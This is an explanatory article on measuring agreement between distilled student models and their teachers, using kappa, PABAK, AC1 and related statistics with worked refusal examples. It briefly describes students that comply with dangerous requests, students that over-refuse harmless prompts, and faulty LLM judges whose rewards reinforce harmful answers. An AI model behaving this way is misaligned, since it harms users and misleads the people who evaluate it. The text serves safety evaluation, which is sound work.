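# When high agreement between student and teacher models hides misalignment

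## What it means for a student model to agree with its teacher

In knowledge distillation, developers train one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger or more capable, and the student is usually cheaper to run. To judge the result, developers often measure agreement, the share of test cases on which both models give the same answer. Agreement is above 99% in some experiments.

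A student can agree with its teacher on a high share of test cases and still be misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways the developer doesn't intend, such as helping with a dangerous request or deceiving the user. The student may differ from its teacher on only a few test cases, but those may be the dangerous requests. It may match a teacher that was itself misaligned. Or the test may contain no case on which the bad behaviour would appear. These failures have different causes, and developers can measure them separately, but not with a single agreement figure.

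### What the teacher supplies

Ordinary supervised training pairs each input with one correct label, such as "cat" for a picture of a cat, and raises the probability that the model gives to that label. A teacher can supply a probability for each possible label. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, gives the example of a teacher that assigns such a picture 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit. From these probabilities the student can also learn that this particular cat resembles a fox more than a rabbit, which it could not learn from the label "cat" alone.

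In the classical form of distillation, which dates from 2015, training minimises a sum of two penalties:

loss = CE(correct label, student) + λ × KL(teacher ‖ student)

CE, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct label. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's (formula below). The number λ sets how much matching the teacher counts in training. Developers often flatten both sets of probabilities first by dividing the models' raw scores by a "temperature" above one, so that small probabilities count for more. Some leave out the correct labels, as Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) did in the main experiments of *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* to study imitation by itself.

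A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A student model can train on its teacher's probabilities at each position, or it can train on answers the teacher has written, as if a person had written them. As Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, training on written answers doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, so it works even when the developer can see only the teacher's replies. The text may include the teacher's reasoning as well as its final answer. Fang and colleagues caution that this reasoning can be noisy, verbose or idiosyncratic in style, and that a student that copies it exactly may learn its surface features more than its substance.

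### Why developers distil, and how often

The usual reason to train a student model is cost. A very large model needs clusters of expensive chips to answer queries at scale, and licences or privacy rules may prevent a user from running it at all. In one case that Fang and colleagues describe, a student with 8 million parameters learned to predict where in a cell a protein resides from two teachers with 650 million and 1.2 billion parameters. Its accuracy was 0.75, against 0.81 and 0.80 for the teachers, a modest loss for a model up to 150 times smaller.

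Song and Zheng list uses of distillation other than shrinking a model, such as combining several specialist models into one and teaching a model to do a task without the extra context it first needed in its prompt. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) used distillation to combine specialists for its V4 models. It trained separate experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, then trained a single student on all of them through on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teachers score it token by token.

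The practice was widespread by 2025 and 2026. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) says the company distilled every model in that family of Flash size and below, keeping only a limited number of the teacher's token probabilities at each position to save storage. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu et al., 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as recent open-weight models whose developers used on-policy distillation. Training on teacher-written text is even more common. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) says most recent language-model distillation takes this form, and *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes reasoning traces from frontier models as routine training data for smaller open models.

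Some distillation happens without the consent of the teacher model's owner. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, alleged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that six Chinese firms had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, in breach of the American companies' terms of use. In the same advisory, the agencies call distillation a legitimate and useful research technique.

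### Two measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of test cases on which two models give the same label. Where the models produce probabilities, the label is the option with the highest one. For n test cases:

raw agreement = (number of cases on which the teacher's top choice equals the student's) / n

This measure ignores everything below the top choice. The KL divergence takes all the options into account. If the teacher gives option k the probability T(k) and the student gives it S(k), then for one test case

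KL(T ‖ S) = Σₖ T(k) × log[ T(k) / S(k) ]

and the average KL divergence is the mean of this quantity over the n cases. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. It grows without limit as the student's probability approaches zero for an option that the teacher supports.

Raw agreement and KL divergence can rank students in opposite orders. For the cat picture, the teacher gives 0.72 to cat, 0.20 to fox, 0.06 to dog and 0.02 to rabbit. Suppose one student gives 0.55 to cat, 0.05 to fox, 0.10 to dog and 0.30 to rabbit. Its top choice is cat, so it agrees with the teacher, and its KL divergence is about 0.39 using natural logarithms. Suppose a second student gives 0.45 to cat, 0.47 to fox, and the same as the teacher to the rest. Its top choice is fox, so it disagrees with the teacher, but its KL divergence is only about 0.17. Raw agreement favours the first student, even though that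 student gives rabbit 0.30 and the teacher gives it 0.02.

The order of the two models also matters. KL(T ‖ S) penalises a student mainly for giving too little probability to options the teacher supports, while the reverse form, KL(S ‖ T), penalises it mainly for putting probability on options to which the teacher gives very little. DeepSeek trained its combined model on the reverse form. A reported KL figure means little unless the reader knows its direction and whose text the developer measured it on.

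### Three questions behind one score

A single agreement score conflates whether the student matches the teacher, whether the teacher is right, and whether the tests cover the cases that matter.

Fidelity is how closely the student reproduces the teacher's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is right. Raw agreement and KL divergence both measure fidelity, but both need careful interpretation. Two unrelated models will still agree wherever both are correct, so part of any agreement score may not come from imitation. The result also depends on which feature of the output the developer compares. Song and Zheng note that a student can closely imitate a teacher's style of answering and still lack the underlying competence.

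A student can have high fidelity to its teacher and still be inaccurate. Stanton and colleagues showed this by training a small classifier of handwritten digits on only 200 images, which left it with a test accuracy of 84% to 86%. They then trained a student with the same architecture to imitate this teacher, using the full set of 60,000 images and up to about 700,000 more from a related collection. With enough examples, the student made the same prediction as the teacher on over 99% of test images. Apart from variation between runs, its accuracy was no better than the teacher's, so it still misclassified roughly one digit in seven. A reader who saw only the 99% agreement could easily mistake the student for an excellent classifier.

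The same researchers found the opposite pattern on a harder set of photographs. The student again had the same design as its teacher, but it never came near 99% agreement, and when it had few images to learn from, it was more accurate than the teacher. A perfect copy would have had exactly the teacher's accuracy, so the student could only do better by copying imperfectly. As the researchers added artificial images to the training set, agreement rose and accuracy fell. Whether more agreement is desirable therefore depends on the teacher, so Fang and colleagues recommend evaluating both how well a student reproduces the teacher and how well it does the task.

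Computing agreement separately on the cases the teacher gets right and the cases it gets wrong helps distinguish shared correct answers from shared errors. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) did this in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* and found that when students picked up their teacher's behaviour to a substantial degree, they often picked up its errors disproportionately.

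The question about test cases is harder because no calculation on the existing cases can answer it. A match on one set of inputs is evidence about inputs of that kind. Fang and colleagues describe a version of this problem that is built into language-model training. When a student learns to match its teacher's next token after passages of reference text, the training controls its behaviour only after passages like those. In use, the student continues from its own text, which may be unlike anything it was trained on. The difference between the inputs tested and the inputs that matter can be even greater for safety. If a developer compares two chatbots on recipes and spreadsheet formulas, even perfect agreement gives very little information about what either does when a user asks for help making a weapon.

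### Counting refusals

Refusals make a convenient example, because a refusal is something that a developer may badly want the student to inherit. Suppose that a developer sends the same n prompts to both models and records for each prompt whether the model refuses. Every prompt falls into one of four cells:

| | Student refuses | Student does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher refuses** | a | b |
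| **Teacher does not refuse** | c | d |

Raw agreement is (a + d) / n. Cell b counts the prompts that only the teacher refuses, and cell c counts those that only the student refuses. The table records only whether each model refuses, so a prompt that both models answer is counted in d even if one answer is accurate and the other is nonsense.

The same counts give three more quantities. The prevalence of a behaviour is the share of test cases that show it, so refusals have a prevalence of (a + b) / n in the teacher and (a + c) / n in the student. The true positive rate, a / (a + b), is the share of the teacher's refusals that the student repeats. The false positive rate, c / (c + d), is the share of the prompts answered by the teacher that the student refuses.

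Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, with a = 80, b = 20, c = 40 and d = 860. Raw agreement is 94%. The prevalence of refusals is 10% in the teacher and 12% in the student. The true positive rate is 80%, and the false positive rate is 40 / 900, or about 4.4%. Raw agreement is in fact a weighted average of how the student does on the two kinds of prompt:

raw agreement = prevalence × true positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false positive rate)

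where the prevalence is the teacher's. In the example this is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.956, which gives the 94% again. The refusals carry a tenth of the weight because they make up a tenth of the teacher's behaviour. How much harm a missed refusal would do does not enter into it.

The word "true" in these names is accurate only if the reference is right. When the teacher is the reference, the true positive rate measures fidelity. To measure correctness, the developer replaces the teacher's rows with labels for what a model ought to do. Suppose human reviewers decide that 130 of the same 1,000 prompts call for a refusal, and the student refuses 90 of those and 30 harmless prompts. Its raw agreement with the reviewers is 93%, almost the same as its agreement with the teacher. But its true positive rate is 69% instead of 80%, because it complied with 40 requests it should have refused.

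If the test set contains no prompt that the teacher refuses, a and b are both zero. The true positive rate is then undefined, because it is zero divided by zero, while raw agreement may well be 100%. Readers can see this immediately if the developer reports the four counts.

### Graders

Agreement scores are also used where no model is imitating another, as with graders. A grader is a person or model that judges another model's outputs, for instance by marking an answer as harmful or harmless. A language model that does this is usually called an LLM judge. Developers use LLM judges because people are too slow and too expensive to read everything a model writes in training.

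Developers also use such graders in training. Google describes using the Gemini model itself to help with quality control during the later stages of training, and using model-generated rewards as a feedback signal. DeepSeek trained each of its V4 experts using reward models, which score outputs against criteria for the task.

To check a grader, a developer can have people label a sample of the same outputs and count how often the grader gives the same label. The same four cells apply, with the human label in place of the teacher's: both call the answer harmful (a), only the human does (b), only the grader does (c), or neither does (d). The three questions also apply, since the human labels can be wrong and the sample can lack difficult cases. But errors have a different consequence when the grader's verdict serves as the reward. A harmful answer in cell b then earns the reward meant for a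 harmless one, and further training makes such answers more frequent.

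## How rare behaviours and unequal rates distort raw agreement and kappa

If a teacher refuses 2% of the test prompts, a student that never refuses loses only two percentage points of raw agreement. Researchers in psychology and medicine had this problem long before language models, for instance when two doctors examined the same patients for a rare disease. Their usual remedy is Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. Kappa compares the agreement between two raters with the agreement expected if their decisions were independent.

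Kappa reveals some failures that raw agreement hides, but its value depends on how common each label is and whether the two raters use each label at the same rate. Statisticians have argued for decades about whether this dependence is a defect.

### Deriving kappa from the four counts

The calculation starts from the same four counts, a to d, as in the earlier table of refusals. The observed agreement, Po, is simply the raw agreement. The next quantity is the agreement to expect if the student's decisions were independent of the teacher's. Write T for the teacher's refusal rate and S for the student's. Under independence, the student refuses the same share of the prompts that the teacher refuses as of the prompts that the teacher answers, namely S. Both models then refuse a share T × S of all prompts, and both answer a share (1 − T) × (1 − S). The sum is the chance agreement:

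Pe = T × S + (1 − T) × (1 − S)

Chance agreement rises quickly as one label comes to dominate. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, calculate it for two raters who use a label equally often. It is 50% when each rater gives the label to half the cases, 58% when each gives it to 70% of them, and 82% when each gives it to 90%. For two models that each refuse 2% of prompts, it is about 96%.

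The difference Po − Pe is the agreement above chance. The most it could be is 1 − Pe, which the raters reach if they agree on every case. Kappa is the ratio of the two:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa is one when the raters agree completely, zero when they agree only as often as independent raters would, and negative when they agree less often than that. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, the teacher refused 10%, the student refused 12%, and raw agreement was 94%. Chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.804, so kappa is 0.136 / 0.196, or 0.69.

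Pe, the agreement expected by chance, is the agreement that the two refusal rates would produce by themselves if the models had no tendency to refuse the same prompts. "Chance" here doesn't mean that either model refuses at random. Pe can be high. The textbook chapter *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives an example in which two observers with entirely unrelated ratings agree on 68% of subjects, while another pair agrees on 80%. A reader who saw only those percentages might conclude that the first pair was doing just slightly worse.

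### Three students and a teacher that rarely refuses

Suppose a developer sends the same 10,000 prompts to a teacher and three students, and the teacher refuses 200 of them. All the numbers are invented.

| | Both refuse (a) | Only teacher refuses (b) | Only student refuses (c) | Neither refuses (d) | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Student A** | 20 | 180 | 80 | 9,720 | 97.4% | 0.12 |
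| **Student B** | 200 | 0 | 260 | 9,540 | 97.4% | 0.59 |
| **Student C** | 0 | 200 | 0 | 9,800 | 98.0% | 0 |

Student A refuses 100 of the 10,000 prompts, or 1%, and the teacher refuses 2%. Chance agreement is 0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9704, so two independent models with these refusal rates would agree on about 9,704 prompts. Student A and the teacher agree on 9,740, which is 36 more than chance. Perfect agreement would be 296 more than chance, so kappa is 36 / 296, or 0.12.

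Student B refuses every prompt the teacher refuses and 260 others. Its refusal rate is 4.6%, which lowers chance agreement to 0.02 × 0.046 + 0.98 × 0.954 = 0.9358. Its raw agreement is the same as Student A's, but that is 382 prompts above chance out of a possible 642, so kappa is 0.59.

Student C never refuses, so it agrees with the teacher on the 98% of prompts that the teacher answers. Chance agreement is 0.02 × 0 + 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, which equals the observed agreement, so kappa is zero.

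Student C has the highest raw agreement, although it has lost the behaviour completely. The number of disagreements is b + c, and b is 200 − a because the teacher refuses 200 prompts. A student therefore disagrees with the teacher more often than Student C does whenever c is larger than a, meaning it adds more refusals than it repeats from the teacher. Student B repeats all 200 refusals but adds 260, so it scores lower than Student C. A developer who chose among these three students by raw agreement would keep the one that complies with every dangerous request.

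Kappa ranks Student B first, Student A second and Student C last. A developer who worries mainly about dangerous requests would probably want that order. But kappa does not measure harm, and the developer might reasonably want another order if the 260 extra refusals were responses to ordinary medical questions and the teacher's 200 refusals were mostly unnecessary.

### The two paradoxes

Kappa became the standard statistic for this kind of problem. Xie's *Agree or Disagree?* cites a count of more than 3,300 articles that referred to Cohen's original paper between 1994 and 2009. Kappa also spread to research on language. *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* urged computational linguists to adopt it from content analysis, because they were defending the reliability of their judgments with several statistics that were hard to interpret or compare.

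In 1988 *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* discussed how strongly kappa depends on the true prevalence of whatever the raters are looking for. Two years later Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti published a pair of papers titled "High agreement but low kappa", which described two paradoxes still associated with kappa.

In the first paradox, which Student A illustrates, two raters can agree on nearly every case and still have a low kappa because one label dominates. In the second, two pairs of raters have the same raw agreement, but the pair whose two raters use the labels at different rates can have the higher kappa.

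The first paradox appears when raw agreement stays at 90% but the mix of labels changes. The teaching note *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* starts with 100 cases on which two observers agree on 45 positives and 45 negatives, and disagree on five cases in each direction. Kappa is 0.80. The note then moves agreed cases from one label to the other and leaves the ten disagreements unchanged. With 65 agreed positives and 25 agreed negatives, kappa falls only to 0.76. It falls much further at the more extreme mixes in Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, to 0.44 with 85 agreed positives and five agreed negatives, and to −0.05 with 90 and none. Kappa falls because chance agreement rises from 50% in the first example to 90.5% in the last.

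The same thing happens with real data. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) analysed data from two veterinary eye specialists who each examined 60 dogs and judged whether an abnormality was severe enough to advise against breeding. For the left eyes, the specialists agreed on 53 of 60 (88%), but kappa was 0.18. The researchers then altered the data, keeping the seven disagreements but splitting the agreed cases almost evenly into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", and kappa rose to 0.77.

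### The prevalence and bias indices

In 1993 Ted Byrt, Janet Bishop and John Carlin proposed two numbers that researchers could report alongside kappa to show which of these effects was present. In terms of the four counts:

prevalence index = (a − d) / n

bias index = (b − c) / n

The prevalence index is zero when the two models agree on as many refusals as non-refusals. It approaches −1 when neither model refuses in nearly all cases, and +1 when both refuse in nearly all cases. It differs from the prevalence of refusals, which is a share between zero and one. The bias index equals the teacher's refusal rate minus the student's, because the prompts that both models refuse cancel out.

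For Student A, the prevalence index is (20 − 9,720) / 10,000 = −0.97 and the bias index is (180 − 80) / 10,000 = 0.01. Almost all the labels fall in one category, and the two refusal rates differ by one percentage point.

Byrt and colleagues also showed how the two indices determine kappa at a given level of raw agreement. Xie writes the relation in this form, with PI and BI for the two indices:

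kappa = (2Po − 1 − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

For Student A this gives (0.948 − 0.9409 + 0.0001) / (1 − 0.9409 + 0.0001), which is 0.12 as before. Both paradoxes follow from the formula. Unless the raters agree on everything, the numerator is smaller than the denominator. Subtracting PI² from both therefore lowers the ratio, so kappa falls as one label becomes more dominant. Adding BI² to both raises the ratio, so kappa rises as the raters' rates move apart. Because both indices are squared, it does not matter which label dominates or which rater uses it more.

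The formula also helps to explain why kappa is 0.12 for Student A and 0.59 for Student B. The two students have the same raw agreement, and their bias indices (0.01 and −0.026) are so close to zero that their squares barely affect kappa. Almost all of the difference comes from the prevalence index, which is −0.97 for Student A and −0.934 for Student B.

The prevalence index depends on the student's behaviour as well as on the test set. The three students saw the same 10,000 prompts and had the same teacher, but Student B's index is nearer to zero than Student A's because Student B and the teacher both refused 200 prompts, while Student A and the teacher both refused only 20. An adjustment that sets the index to zero for both students, as in the variant of kappa that Byrt and colleagues called PABAK, also erases this difference between them.

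### Raters who lean in opposite directions

Shankar and Bangdiwala illustrate the second paradox with tables of 100 cases that two raters label "yes" or "no". The arithmetic is the same if the raters are two models and "yes" means a refusal. The prompts could, for example, be about contested subjects on which both models often refuse.

| | Both refuse | Only first refuses | Only second refuses | Neither refuses | Refusal rates | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
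|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both refuse more than half** | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 60% and 70% | 60% | 54% | 0.13 |
| **One refuses more than half, the other less** | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 60% and 30% | 60% | 46% | 0.26 |

Two pairs of models each agree on 60 of 100 prompts. In the first pair, both models lean towards refusing, so they would agree fairly often by chance. In the second pair, one model leans towards refusing and the other towards answering, so chance agreement is less likely. The second pair's 60% agreement is therefore further above chance, and its kappa is twice as high.

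These two tables differ in both the prevalence index and the bias index, so they don't isolate the effect of unequal rates. Another comparison by Shankar and Bangdiwala does, using one table with counts of 40, 20, 20 and 20 and another with counts of 40, 35, 5 and 20. Both tables have 60% raw agreement and the same numbers of agreed refusals and agreed answers. Only the split of the disagreements changes, from even to mostly one way, and kappa rises from 0.17 to 0.24. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves that, in general, at a fixed level of raw agreement, kappa is lower for judges with similar label rates than for judges with different ones. The result also holds for more than two labels.

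When two pairs of models have the same raw agreement, kappa can be higher for the pair whose refusal rates differ more. This is partly justified. Models that refuse 60% and 30% of prompts can agree on at most 70% of them, while models that refuse 60% and 70% can agree on up to 90%. At the same raw agreement, the first pair is therefore much closer to its maximum, and in that sense its decisions about individual prompts are better aligned. But kappa takes the refusal rates as given. If a developer wants the student to inherit the teacher's behaviour, a student that refuses half as often has already failed in an important respect, and a higher kappa would be a poor reason to prefer it. Both refusal rates should therefore be reported beside kappa.

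When the behaviour is rare and raw agreement is high, though, the second paradox matters very little, and the first is the greater concern. The bias index cannot be larger than the share of prompts on which the models disagree, which is 2.6% for Student A, and kappa depends on the square of the index, which is then less than 0.001. If Student A's 20 joint refusals and 9,720 joint answers stay fixed, kappa is 0.120 when each model alone refuses half of the 260 prompts on which they disagree, and 0.130 when the teacher alone refuses all 260.

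### Equal refusal rates on different prompts

A bias index of zero means that two models refuse equally often, which can be true even if they never refuse the same prompt. Developers sometimes compare refusal rates as a quick check on whether a new model is as cautious as an old one, but equal rates can be falsely reassuring.

Suppose a fourth student refuses 200 of the 10,000 prompts, the same number as the teacher, but none of the same prompts. The counts are a = 0, b = 200, c = 200 and d = 9,600. The bias index is zero and raw agreement is 96%. Chance agreement is 96.08%, since two independent models with these refusal rates would refuse four of the same prompts on average, so kappa is −0.02. If the student refused the same 200 prompts as the teacher, the bias index would still be zero, but kappa would be one.

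Shankar and Bangdiwala's table with a kappa of −0.05 has the same structure. Both raters say "yes" to 95 cases in 100 and "no" to five. They agree on 90 cases, but never on a "no". Feinstein and Cicchetti would rightly call this high agreement with low kappa. A value near zero also seems appropriate, because the raters disagree on every case that either of them labels "no".

### Why kappa does not carry over from one test set to another

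The fairest complaint against kappa is that it changes when the student does not. Suppose human reviewers have decided which prompts call for a refusal, and a student refuses 95% of those prompts and answers 95% of the rest. These two rates, the true positive rate and the true negative rate, stay fixed. Only the proportion of harmful prompts in the test set changes. For 10,000 prompts, the results are:

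| Share of prompts that call for refusal | Correct refusals | Harmless prompts refused | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 of 5,000 | 250 of 5,000 | 95% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 950 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 95% | 0.76 |
| 2% | 190 of 200 | 490 of 9,800 | 95% | 0.41 |
| 1% | 95 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 95% | 0.26 |

When 1% of prompts are harmful, chance agreement is 0.01 × 0.059 + 0.99 × 0.941, or about 0.932, and kappa is 0.018 / 0.068, or about 0.26. One developer might test this student on a collection that is half harmful prompts and report a kappa of 0.90, while another might test it on a sample of ordinary traffic and report 0.26. A reader comparing the two figures would conclude that the second developer had a much worse student.

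*Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data* (Chen, Faris and colleagues, 2009) found similar but smaller shifts in hospital records. The study compared the diagnosis codes for 4,008 hospital stays in Alberta with the findings of reviewers who read the full medical charts. For high blood pressure, kappa was 0.72 in the whole random sample, where 22% of patients had a code for the condition. It was 0.69 among patients with a code for at least one of three heart and circulation conditions, 79% of whom had the high blood pressure code. It was 0.82 in a sample the researchers selected so that exactly half the patients had that code. The coders, reviewers and charts were the same throughout, and only the selection of patients differed. Raw agreement also changed slightly, from 89% in the first two samples to 91% in the last, so the mix of labels doesn't account for the entire change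 in kappa.

Chen and colleagues point out that a sample with equal numbers of cases and non-cases automatically pushes kappa towards its maximum, so it is easy to get a flattering figure without meaning to mislead. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* recommends this balance when planning a reliability study. That is sensible for finding out whether raters can tell the labels apart, and it gives the test set more of the rare cases, but the resulting kappa doesn't describe agreement where one label is rare.

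This most affects the verbal scales that many researchers use to interpret kappa. The best known, from 1977, calls values up to 0.20 "slight", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Xie compares it with two other popular scales, and a kappa of 0.78 is "substantial" on one, "good" on another and "very good" on the third. More importantly, no fixed threshold accounts for the mix of labels. The student in the table above would be rated anywhere from "fair" to "excellent" on Xie's version of the 1977 scale, depending on the choice of prompts. Kowalska and colleagues likewise warn against comparing kappas across data sets with different prevalence or bias.

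Critics also object to how kappa models chance. Two expert raters may both give one label to nearly every case because nearly every case deserves it. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains the objection that kappa does not account for such expertise, because it calculates chance agreement from the label rates as if the raters were always guessing. Xie gives the extreme case, in which one rater uses a single label throughout and kappa is zero whatever the raw agreement. If both raters do this, kappa is undefined. Xie finds it hard to believe that two qualified professionals who agree on 90% of cases could have no reliability.

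### When a low kappa is a correct warning

Kappa's defenders reply that the statistic is meant to depend on label rates. Vach and Gerke show that, at fixed raw agreement, kappa falls as one label comes to dominate, and they write that this is "exactly what is desired". Their reason is that raters have little room to disagree when a label is rare. If two raters each give a label to 15% of cases, they will agree on at least 70% of cases, even if they apply the label to entirely different ones.

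When refusals are rare, the models' refusal rates limit raw agreement to a very narrow range. The teacher refuses 200 prompts and Student A refuses 100. If they refused entirely different prompts, they would disagree on 300 and agree on 97.0%. If the teacher also refused every prompt that Student A refused, they would disagree on 100 and agree on 99.0%. Student A's actual agreement, 97.4%, is much closer to the bottom of this range. Student B's refusal rate allows agreement between 93.4% and 97.4%, and its actual agreement is also 97.4%. The same raw agreement is therefore a poor result for Student A and the best possible for Student B, and only kappa reflects this difference.

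The hospital study gives some independent evidence that a low kappa can reflect a real problem with the data. For weight loss, the diagnosis codes and the chart review agreed on 96% of patients, but kappa was just 0.19. The reviewers found weight loss in 3.7% of patients, and the codes recorded it for only about one in eight of those. Chen and colleagues trace this to the coding guidelines, which tell hospital staff not to code weight loss that may have no bearing on treatment or length of stay, even if the chart mentions it. The codes were a bad record of weight loss, as the low kappa indicated, so the 96% agreement was misleading.

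A rare label does not always produce a low kappa. In the same study, cancer that had spread was about as rare as weight loss, at 4.4% of patients by chart review, but the codes captured roughly four-fifths of those cases and kappa was 0.83. In the eye examinations, ratings were nearly as unbalanced for right eyes as for left, with prevalence indices of 0.78 and 0.85. Each specialist found six or seven severe cases among the right eyes, they agreed on six, and kappa was 0.91. Among the left eyes, at least one specialist judged eight to be severe, but they agreed on only one, and kappa was 0.18. Sixty dogs are too few for precise estimates, but the low left-eye kappa seems to reflect real disagreement about severe cases, not prevalence alone.

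This defence of kappa can go too far when the condition is rare. According to Xie, Werner Vach argued in 2005 for separating kappa's intended dependence on the raters' label rates from its dependence on how common the condition truly is, which he considered negligible. That is roughly right at moderate rates. With the true positive and true negative rates both fixed at 95%, kappa drops only from 0.90 to 0.85 as the share of harmful prompts falls from 50% to 20%. It is clearly wrong at 1%, where kappa is 0.26.

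The low kappa at 1% still reflects a real problem. The student correctly refuses 95 harmful prompts but wrongly refuses 495 harmless ones, so about five of every six refusals are mistakes. At 50%, only one in 20 is. The student's tendencies are the same in both settings, but its refusals are much less reliable at 1%. A developer interested in those tendencies should measure the true positive and true negative rates directly. Kappa is more useful for comparing several students on one fixed set of prompts, because the teacher's refusals don't change and the objection about different test sets doesn't apply.

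In 2004, Helena Kraemer and colleagues, whom Xie also quotes, defended kappas of exactly zero on the ground that either the raters are failing to detect differences among the cases or the cases have no differences to detect. This defence is persuasive for distillation, because a high kappa from a test set without refusals would overstate what the test had shown. But the two explanations call for different responses. Student C has a kappa of zero because it missed all 200 refusals, so its developer needs a different student. Another student would also have a kappa of zero if the teacher refused nothing and the student refused a single prompt in 10,000, but its developer would need a test set that includes prompts the teacher refuses.

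A low kappa above zero is just as ambiguous, since it can come from too many refusals or too few. In the 1% test set, 100 of the 10,000 prompts are harmful. A student that refuses 95 of them and 495 harmless prompts has a kappa of 0.26 and raw agreement of 95%. A student that refuses only 15 of the harmful prompts, and nothing else, also has a kappa of 0.26, but its raw agreement is 99.2%. The first student is irritating to use, but the second complies with 85 of the 100 harmful prompts. For this reason, Chen and colleagues advise researchers to publish all four cells of the table along with kappa. With the reviewers in the teacher's place, cells a, b, c and d are 95, 5, 495 and 9,405 for the first student, and 15, 85, 0 and 9,900 for the second.

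## What the alternatives to kappa measure, and which of them hide rare failures

Many replacements for kappa have been proposed by its critics. Some keep kappa's structure but estimate chance agreement differently, so that a rare label no longer pulls the value down. Others measure agreement on each label separately. The choice of measure can change which student looks best. Student B has the highest kappa of the three invented students because it repeats all 200 of the teacher's refusals, but Student C, which never refuses, scores highest on PABAK and AC1, two popular replacements.

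### Different estimates of chance

Kappa, Scott's pi, PABAK and AC1 all have the form (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the raw agreement and Pe is the chance agreement. They differ only in Pe. Rearranging the formula makes the effect of Pe easier to see:

coefficient = 1 − (1 − Po) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement rate to the rate expected by chance. Student A and the teacher disagree on 2.6% of prompts, and kappa's model of chance predicts 2.96%, so the ratio is 0.88 and kappa is 0.12. If the expected rate were 50%, the same 2.6% would look trivial.

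Scott's pi, from 1955, treats the two raters as if they shared one label rate. With p for the average of the two models' refusal rates, chance agreement is

Pe (pi) = p² + (1 − p)²

Pi is almost identical to kappa when the two models' rates are close, and lower when they differ. For the earlier pair of models that refused 60% and 30% of prompts and agreed on 60%, kappa is 0.26 and pi is 0.19. A developer who wants the student to inherit the teacher's refusal rate may therefore prefer pi.

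Krippendorff's alpha also allows any number of raters, missing labels, and labels that differ by degree. For two raters who label every case, it is nearly the same as pi. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, trace the difference to a correction that multiplies the expected disagreement by M / (M − 1), where M is the total number of labels. Here M is 20,000, so the correction has no visible effect.

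PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa of Byrt, Bishop and Carlin, fixes chance agreement at 50% whatever labels the raters use:

PABAK = (Po − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2Po − 1

Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is the value kappa would have at the same raw agreement if the prevalence index and the bias index were both zero. Its chance term is 1/2 for two labels and 1/k for k labels. Because PABAK is a linear rescaling of raw agreement, it always ranks two students in the same order as raw agreement does.

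AC1 has a more elaborate justification. The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed it in the early 2000s and set out the full argument in 2008. Vach and Gerke summarise the derivation as follows:

1. Each rater is certain about some cases and flips a fair coin for the others.
2. Agreement by chance occurs when the raters agree and at least one of them flipped a coin. If at least one flipped, they agree half the time, so chance agreement is half the probability that at least one flipped.
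3. Nobody can observe that probability. Gwet approximates it by 4p(1 − p), which is one when the labels are evenly split and zero when every case gets the same label. The reasoning is that an even split may be a sign of guessing.
4. Half of this quantity is the chance agreement:

Pe (AC1) = 2p(1 − p)

For Student A, p is 1.5%, so chance agreement is 0.03 under AC1 and 0.97 under kappa. Dividing the observed disagreement of 2.6% by 1 − 0.03 and subtracting the result from 1 gives an AC1 of 0.973.

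For two raters and two labels, AC1's chance-agreement term, 2p(1 − p), is always between zero and one half, so AC1 always lies between PABAK and raw agreement. When raw agreement is 97.4%, AC1 is between 0.948 and 0.974, even if every disagreement is a dangerous request that the student answered.

### Measuring each label separately

In the second of their 1990 papers on kappa's paradoxes, Cicchetti and Feinstein recommended two numbers in place of one:

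positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c)

negative agreement = 2d / (2d + b + c)

Positive agreement is the fraction of all refusals by the two models that the other model matched, counting a prompt twice if both refuse it. It gives the probability that a refusal picked at random from this total was for a prompt the other model also refused. Henrica de Vet and colleagues argued in the *BMJ* in 2013 that clinicians need this kind of information more than kappa, since a doctor who has made a diagnosis wants to know how likely a colleague is to make it too. In machine learning, the same formula is called the F1 score, with the teacher's labels as the correct answers.

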